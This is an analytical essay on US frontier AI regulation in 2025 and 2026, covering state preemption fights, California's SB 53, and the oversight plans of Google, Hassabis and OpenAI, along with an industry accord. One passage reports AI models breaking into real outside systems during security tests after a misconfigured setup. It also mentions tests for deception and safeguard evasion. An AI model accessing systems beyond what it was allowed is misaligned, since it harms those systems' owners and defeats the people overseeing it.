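This went well beyond the March requests from OpenAI and Google, which had concentrated on frontier models. According to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), the lobbying group TechNet had also made a narrower request, for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models, lasting "until national standards are adopted". A pause of that kind gives Congress a reason to write the standards, whereas the House version would have lasted ten years whether or not Congress acted.

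At the May hearing, Altman said he wasn't sure what a ten-year pause would mean in practice, but that a single, light federal approach sounded great. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

The administration's Action Plan, published later that month, proposed making federal funding depend on how states regulated AI but did not explicitly call for preemption, as American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan* explained. The threat was weak, as the Institute for Law & AI found it hard to identify any significant AI-related funding that states stood to lose.

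By August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Congress considered a moratorium again in November and again failed to pass one.

PYMNTS reported that Meta put tens of millions of dollars into two political committees focused on state politics that summer. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed a separate committee, Leading the Future, with his own money rather than OpenAI's.

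### Europe's code, OpenAI's letter and SB 53

The companies split over the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps companies meet duties that the EU's AI Act makes mandatory. For example, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which may be before training begins. The code calls for developers of the most capable models to provide a safety framework and a report on each model before its release. OpenAI and Google signed, though Google had complained about European regulation in March. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected to legal uncertainties and to "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as AI Magazine (2025) reported. Meta still had to obey the Act and would have to show its compliance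 in some other way.

In a letter to Newsom on 12 August, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed the European code, as OpenAI had. He asked for the same treatment for a developer that had a safety agreement with a federal body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute.

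These substitutes differ in strength. A company that follows the European code still has to write a framework and report on its models, though officials in Brussels would check its work instead of officials in California. An agreement with CAISI is voluntary and could require much less. If California had accepted such an agreement as compliance, it would have turned a legal duty into something close to the bargain OpenAI proposed in March, without any action by Congress.

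Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| When the duty applies | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Continuously, once it counts as a large developer | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk; review it every year |
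| Before or at the release of a new model | Publish a report on the model; large developers must add a summary of their risk assessments |
| While using models internally | Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks, normally every three months |
| After a serious safety incident | Report it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It leaves out SB 1047's requirements for a shutdown capability and an outside audit, and its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or about 0.7% of the cost of the $139 million training run in the earlier example. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of roughly 10% of that cost for a first violation, but California can impose the SB 53 fine before anyone has been hurt.

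SB 53 has no duty tied to the start of a particular training run. This matters less for OpenAI, Google and Meta than for a newcomer, because a large developer must already have a framework in force when it begins its next model. That framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. A newcomer could start its first large training run without the written plan that SB 1047 would have required.

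OpenAI welcomed SB 53 as a step towards harmonising state and federal rules, and Meta called it a positive step. The law gave OpenAI only a small part of what it had asked for in August. It lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Google's view is harder to establish. Bloomberg Government reported that in August the director of state government relations at Chamber of Progress, a trade group Google belonged to, had accused lawmakers of driving innovation away, but that is weak evidence of what Google itself thought.

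### The December executive order

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. It also directed officials to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws, according to the National Governors Association's *The White House National Legislative Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

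The order could not override SB 53 by itself. That would take an act of Congress, as OpenAI had pointed out in a footnote in March. Until Congress acted, the administration would have to persuade judges that a state law conflicted with the Constitution or an existing federal law.

The White House published its recommendations to Congress in 2026. The governors' association lists seven areas that they cover, including child protection, intellectual property, free speech and the workforce, but not catastrophic risks from frontier models. Common Dreams quotes the recommendation that "States should not be permitted to regulate AI development". Kwon had similarly proposed in 2024 that states regulate uses of AI and the federal government regulate the models. If Congress barred states from regulating development and placed no duties on developers itself, no American government would regulate how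 they train models.

### Is a patchwork worse than no rule?

The companies are right that one set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty. A developer releases the same model across the country, and the time its lawyers spend comparing state definitions does not make the model safer. Small companies suffer most because they have fewer people to do this work. Kaplan said in a sponsored interview, Axios' *Inside the AI race*, that state legislators had introduced about 1,100 AI bills in 2025, creating a patchwork that would be very hard to comply with.

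But counting bills exaggerates the burden, because most never become law and some place no requirements on private companies, as IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* noted. By August, Bloomberg Government counted five states that had passed significant AI laws.

The cost of complying with state laws depends on how much their requirements differ. If ten states require the same published framework, a developer only has to write one. If one state requires incident reports within 15 days and another within 72 hours, the developer can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. Compliance is harder when states require different tests for the same danger, or when one requires a company to publish something that another wants kept secret. States can also reduce these differences by copying each other. New York's governor signed a frontier AI law in December 2025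 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53.

Preemption solves the problem of conflicting state duties only if a federal duty replaces them. Otherwise, it simply removes them. If Congress had overridden SB 53 in 2025 and done nothing else, OpenAI would no longer have had a legal duty to follow its own safety framework or report serious incidents, though it might have continued to do so voluntarily.

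Google answered that existing law would still apply and that regulators should build on the rules they already have for particular sectors. Like Google's 2023 hub-and-spoke plan, this leaves a gap for dangers that belong to no single sector, such as the theft of model weights.

OpenAI argued that state laws handicap American companies in competition with China, because the laws are harder to enforce against Chinese companies. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* made a similar case, citing the progress of the Chinese AI products DeepSeek and Manus. The argument has some merit, since California would struggle to collect a fine from a foreign laboratory whose model people download for free. But the federal government would also struggle, so the argument is a reason to keep any American rule light and doesn't show that the rule should be federal.

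Altman's worry about setting standards too early is a better reason to wait. A law that fixes a particular test could force companies to keep running it after researchers have found a better one. SB 53 largely avoids this problem by requiring each developer to choose its own methods, publish them and follow them. In June 2026, OpenAI addressed the patchwork problem more directly by proposing to write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

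## The 2026 plans for federal oversight of the most capable models

About three weeks after OpenAI's June 2026 proposal, Google published *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). The plan treats frontier models separately from everyday AI products, which Google thought existing law could mostly handle. For frontier models, it proposes a new national body, the Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO). In 2023, Google had opposed a "Department of AI" and wanted each industry's existing regulator to oversee AI. FARO would not be a government department, but it would cover dangers that belong to no single industry, which the 2023 plan had left out.

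### How Google's regulator would work

FARO would be a self-regulatory organisation, funded by AI companies to set and enforce rules for its own members. An agency such as the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department would supervise it and have the final say. Its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. Google modelled it partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

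A company would become a member if it had developed a frontier model. At first, "frontier model" could mean one trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. Google thought compute alone was a poor guide to danger, so NIST or FARO would soon replace that threshold with a test of whether a model could give serious help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under this wording, a company would join only after training its first frontier model.

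Each developer would start by publishing and following a safety framework. The framework would define risk levels and the safeguards for each, protect unreleased weights, plan for serious incidents and set up internal oversight. An outside firm would audit the company every year. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, the company would attest to FARO that it had followed its framework and applied suitable standards for testing and safeguards.

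The early audits would be "procedural". If a company's framework promised to test whether a model could help with biological weapons, the auditor would check that the company had run the test, but not whether the test was adequate. Once FARO had adopted technical standards, it could require audits of the models themselves.

Google also wanted limits on what auditors could see and publish. Auditors would review a predefined set of documents, the company could respond to their findings before the report became final, and the report would go to FARO in confidence. Secrecy is sensible when a report describes how to get around a model's safeguards, but it would leave the public relying on FARO to act on a report that found problems.

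It is unclear how much of this would be binding. Google said FINRA and similar bodies "write and enforce binding rules on their members", but Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, called the audits "voluntary". This probably means that procedural audits would be voluntary at first, and that FARO could make the later, technical audits compulsory.

Google's position on state law was milder than in 2025, when it asked for preemption. It now wanted the federal government to be "the lead jurisdiction" on matters important to national security, and noted that it had supported state laws requiring frameworks and incident reports. Its chapter on frontier models did not ask Congress to override those laws, though its call for a "unified framework" suggests it favored doing so.

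Google did not propose that developers notify anyone of a training run or get permission for it. But FARO would maintain standards for "building, testing, and deploying" models, and standards for building could cover training. An existing member would also have to follow its framework while training its next model, much as a large developer must under SB 53.

### Hassabis's review before release

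Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a stricter version on 14 July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He also proposed a body modelled on FINRA and funded mostly by industry, with independent experts and open-source representatives on its board. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the body had shown that its assessment worked, frontier models would have to pass it "to be deployed in the US market".

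Requiring models to pass the assessment would amount to licensing their release. Under Google's white paper, by contrast, a company would vouch for its own compliance. Hassabis did not say when the requirement would begin or who would decide that the assessment was ready. But he wanted the body itself running within months, ideally before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

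The body would eventually write tests that developers had not seen, to prevent them from training their models to pass. Some tests would check for deception or attempts to get around safeguards. The rules could cover open and closed models from any country, although a foreign laboratory could still post its models' weights online for Americans to download.

Hassabis did not propose any requirements that would apply before training. He would identify frontier models by their benchmark scores, so a model would have to exist before the rules applied to it. But he said the framework could become stricter if necessary, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". He did not explain who could order a slowdown. It would affect training runs, as would the cap on annual growth that OpenAI's founders suggested in 2023.

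### OpenAI's compulsory test without a veto

Khan's blueprint for OpenAI, dated 2 June, gives the main role to a government body, CAISI. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the law would require the most capable models to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model and have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

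OpenAI's plan would require testing but treat the results as advisory. Hassabis would start with voluntary testing and later make a model's release depend on the result. OpenAI's plan would give the public more information than the voluntary partnership the company proposed in 2025. But unless another law prevented it, a company could still release a model that federal testers thought dangerous.

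The blueprint also calls for yearly independent audits, incident reports, protection of unreleased weights and enforceable penalties for violations. OpenAI wanted Congress to build on three state laws: SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Congress would then preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. Unlike OpenAI's 2025 request, this would replace the state duties with federal ones.

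OpenAI wanted other states to copy California, New York and Illinois until Congress acted. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote that California had established the basic disclosures, New York had shown that another state could adopt them, and Illinois had added independent checks. Lehane thought states should leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts. OpenAI had objected to state action more broadly in 2024, when Kwon wanted all rules on frontier models to be federal.

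OpenAI did not revive the licence Altman had proposed in 2023, or the registration of training runs. But Khan acknowledged that tests triggered by deployment "may not provide governments with sufficient visibility". The blueprint would add periodic assessments by certified outsiders, covering security, powerful models used inside the company, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors. These assessments would not depend on a release, so they could take place while a company was training its next model. The government would get information about development but no power to stop a training run.

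| Question | Google | Hassabis | OpenAI, in Khan's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees developers? | Industry-funded body under a federal agency | Industry-funded body under federal oversight | CAISI, with private auditors and assessors |
| What happens before release? | Developer attests that it followed its framework | Voluntary review, later a compulsory pass | Compulsory evaluation, with no veto |
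| What happens to state law? | Federal government leads on national security | No position | Congress preempts laws on the same risks |
| Is there a duty tied to the start of training? | No | No | No |

### Meta and the regulator it resisted

Meta's position is harder to establish because much of the evidence comes from press accounts of private exchanges. In late June, it was the only major American developer that had not agreed to let the government review its most capable models, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026). By then, CAISI had tested models from several rivals. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* describes agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic.

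Meanwhile, the White House was considering a regulator like the one Hassabis wanted. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, cited a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal. Constantin (2026) reported in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that by September there were two options, both run by industry. One resembled FINRA, and the other was a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's.

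Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, raised concerns about a national regulator in a call with Trump in the week of 17 August. He did not ask Trump to drop the plan, but wanted the regulator's appointees to share the president's light-touch approach, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). That account relies on an unnamed White House official. The headline of Tech Times UK's *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026) adds the warning that "even a month" could put America's lead over China at risk. If Zuckerberg said this, it is an objection to the kind of 30-day review Hassabis had proposed.

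In September, Zuckerberg wrote publicly that every laboratory had "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely, and that companies already faced significant liability. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he was responding to calls for a coordinated slowdown, which Altman had supported. Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, without asking competitors to do the same. Meta was therefore able to wait longer than a month when it made the decision itself, though this doesn't show that it would have accepted a regulator's decision.

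Meta's view of state AI laws is still clearest in its 2025 complaints that they form a patchwork. Meta made its latest commitment on federal oversight in December 2026, through a White House accord that Zuckerberg had helped write.

### The accord and its auditors

OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the accord on 29 September. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to Zuckerberg, and *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that he had drafted the accord. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

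The accord's signatories promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other. It had no legal force, though the White House was considering making it binding.

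The companies agreed on dates when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, listed them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team; hire an outside auditor; announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

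The accord sets no date for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The standards are also internal, so the arrangement resembles the procedural audits in Google's plan. None of the dates depends on when a company starts training a model or releases one.

### Voluntary access and forced withdrawal

The government had already acted more forcefully than the accord suggests. On 1 June, an executive order from Trump called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. According to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), it put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks, whereas OpenAI wanted civilian scientists at CAISI to do this.

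On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the result a licensing system in practice.

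That description fits the government's power better than its procedure. The licence Altman proposed in 2023 would also have let an agency take a model off the market, but applicants would have had standards to meet. In August, the White House planned to share its testing framework only with companies that might take part, Fortune (2026) reported after a meeting that OpenAI and Meta attended. A company can't easily prepare for a test if it hasn't seen the rules, and outsiders can't judge whether the government treats competing companies equally.

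Lehane complained in July that the government was testing models before finishing the framework. He called this understandable but wanted a "consistent and repeatable approach". After the June interventions, even companies that disliked regulation had a practical reason to want a formal federal process, because the alternative was an informal one. This may help explain why OpenAI and Google asked for more federal oversight in 2026 than in 2025, although OpenAI's blueprint came out before Anthropic's withdrawal.

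### The bills in Congress

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of frontier developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would not directly cover most businesses that only use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

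The draft offered more in return for preempting state laws than the ten-year moratorium of 2025 did, because it included federal duties. Companies would also undergo audits every six months, whether or not they were about to release a model. House Democrats nevertheless rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

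Members of both parties then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Baeza Garcia (2026) described it in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers.

OpenAI's Lehane called the work on the Obernolte–Trahan draft "a productive step forward" and said many of the draft's provisions deserved support, but he did not endorse all of it. Google's chapter on frontier models, published three weeks after the draft, did not mention any federal bill. Zuckerberg's remarks in September about liability and incentives suggest that Meta saw less need for new duties, but he was discussing a slowdown, so they are weak evidence of Meta's view on either bill.

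### What the summer's incidents imply about timing

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that their models had entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic said its models had been told they were in a simulation, but that a setup mistake had connected them to the internet.

The harm came after training and outside any public release. A duty triggered by release, such as Google's attestation or Hassabis's 30-day review, would therefore not have covered it. Notice before training might not have helped either, because an agency that knew a company was about to train a large model would not have known that someone would later misconfigure a test.

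A rule about how companies run their tests would have been more useful. It could require them to cut test systems off from the internet and check the connection before each run. Lawmakers could apply it before training begins, so that the safeguards are ready when the model is, but it would have to stay in force throughout testing. OpenAI's periodic assessments could check for this kind of weakness. The December commitments address it more directly, with controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

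These incidents are limited evidence about timing in general. The companies were testing hacking ability, so they had told the models to break into something. A stolen model or a dangerous public release would call for different safeguards.

### Can the industry police itself?

Critics doubt that a body funded by AI companies would be independent of them. Khanna (2026), the Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley, objected that the September pledge had no penalties or timeline, and that nobody lets airlines certify their own planes. The December dates supplied a timeline but no penalties. Constantin saw a pattern of binding reviews becoming voluntary after the industry contacted the government. The order of events fits that account, but it doesn't prove that lobbying caused each change.

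FINRA is a stronger precedent than the accord because federal law requires most stockbrokers who deal with the public to join it, and it can fine them or expel them from the business. Google's proposed body would need a similar law. The white paper describes enforceable standards but no penalty for a developer that refuses to join.

Another problem is the small number of frontier developers. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so it doesn't depend much on any one of them. A body for frontier AI might depend on half a dozen companies for its money and some of its directors. Those companies could enforce the rules leniently against each other, or write rules that suit themselves and slow down a challenger. Independent directors and a government veto would help, but a veto works only if the supervising agency understands the rules well enough to know when to use it.

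Google replies that an industry-funded body could pay market salaries, hire people who understand the technology and obtain security clearances for them. Hassabis argued that the body could also update its tests about every three months, far faster than Congress can amend a law. These are serious advantages, and they address Blumenthal's 2023 worry that an agency would be short of money and scientists.

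But a government body could have most of these advantages too. Khan proposed letting CAISI hire quickly, offer competitive pay and change its standards as the technology develops. Altman was among those who praised Hassabis's idea, according to Peers's *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, although OpenAI's own blueprint relied on CAISI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day. Such an agency would have the power critics want, but would start using it before it had much experience testing models.
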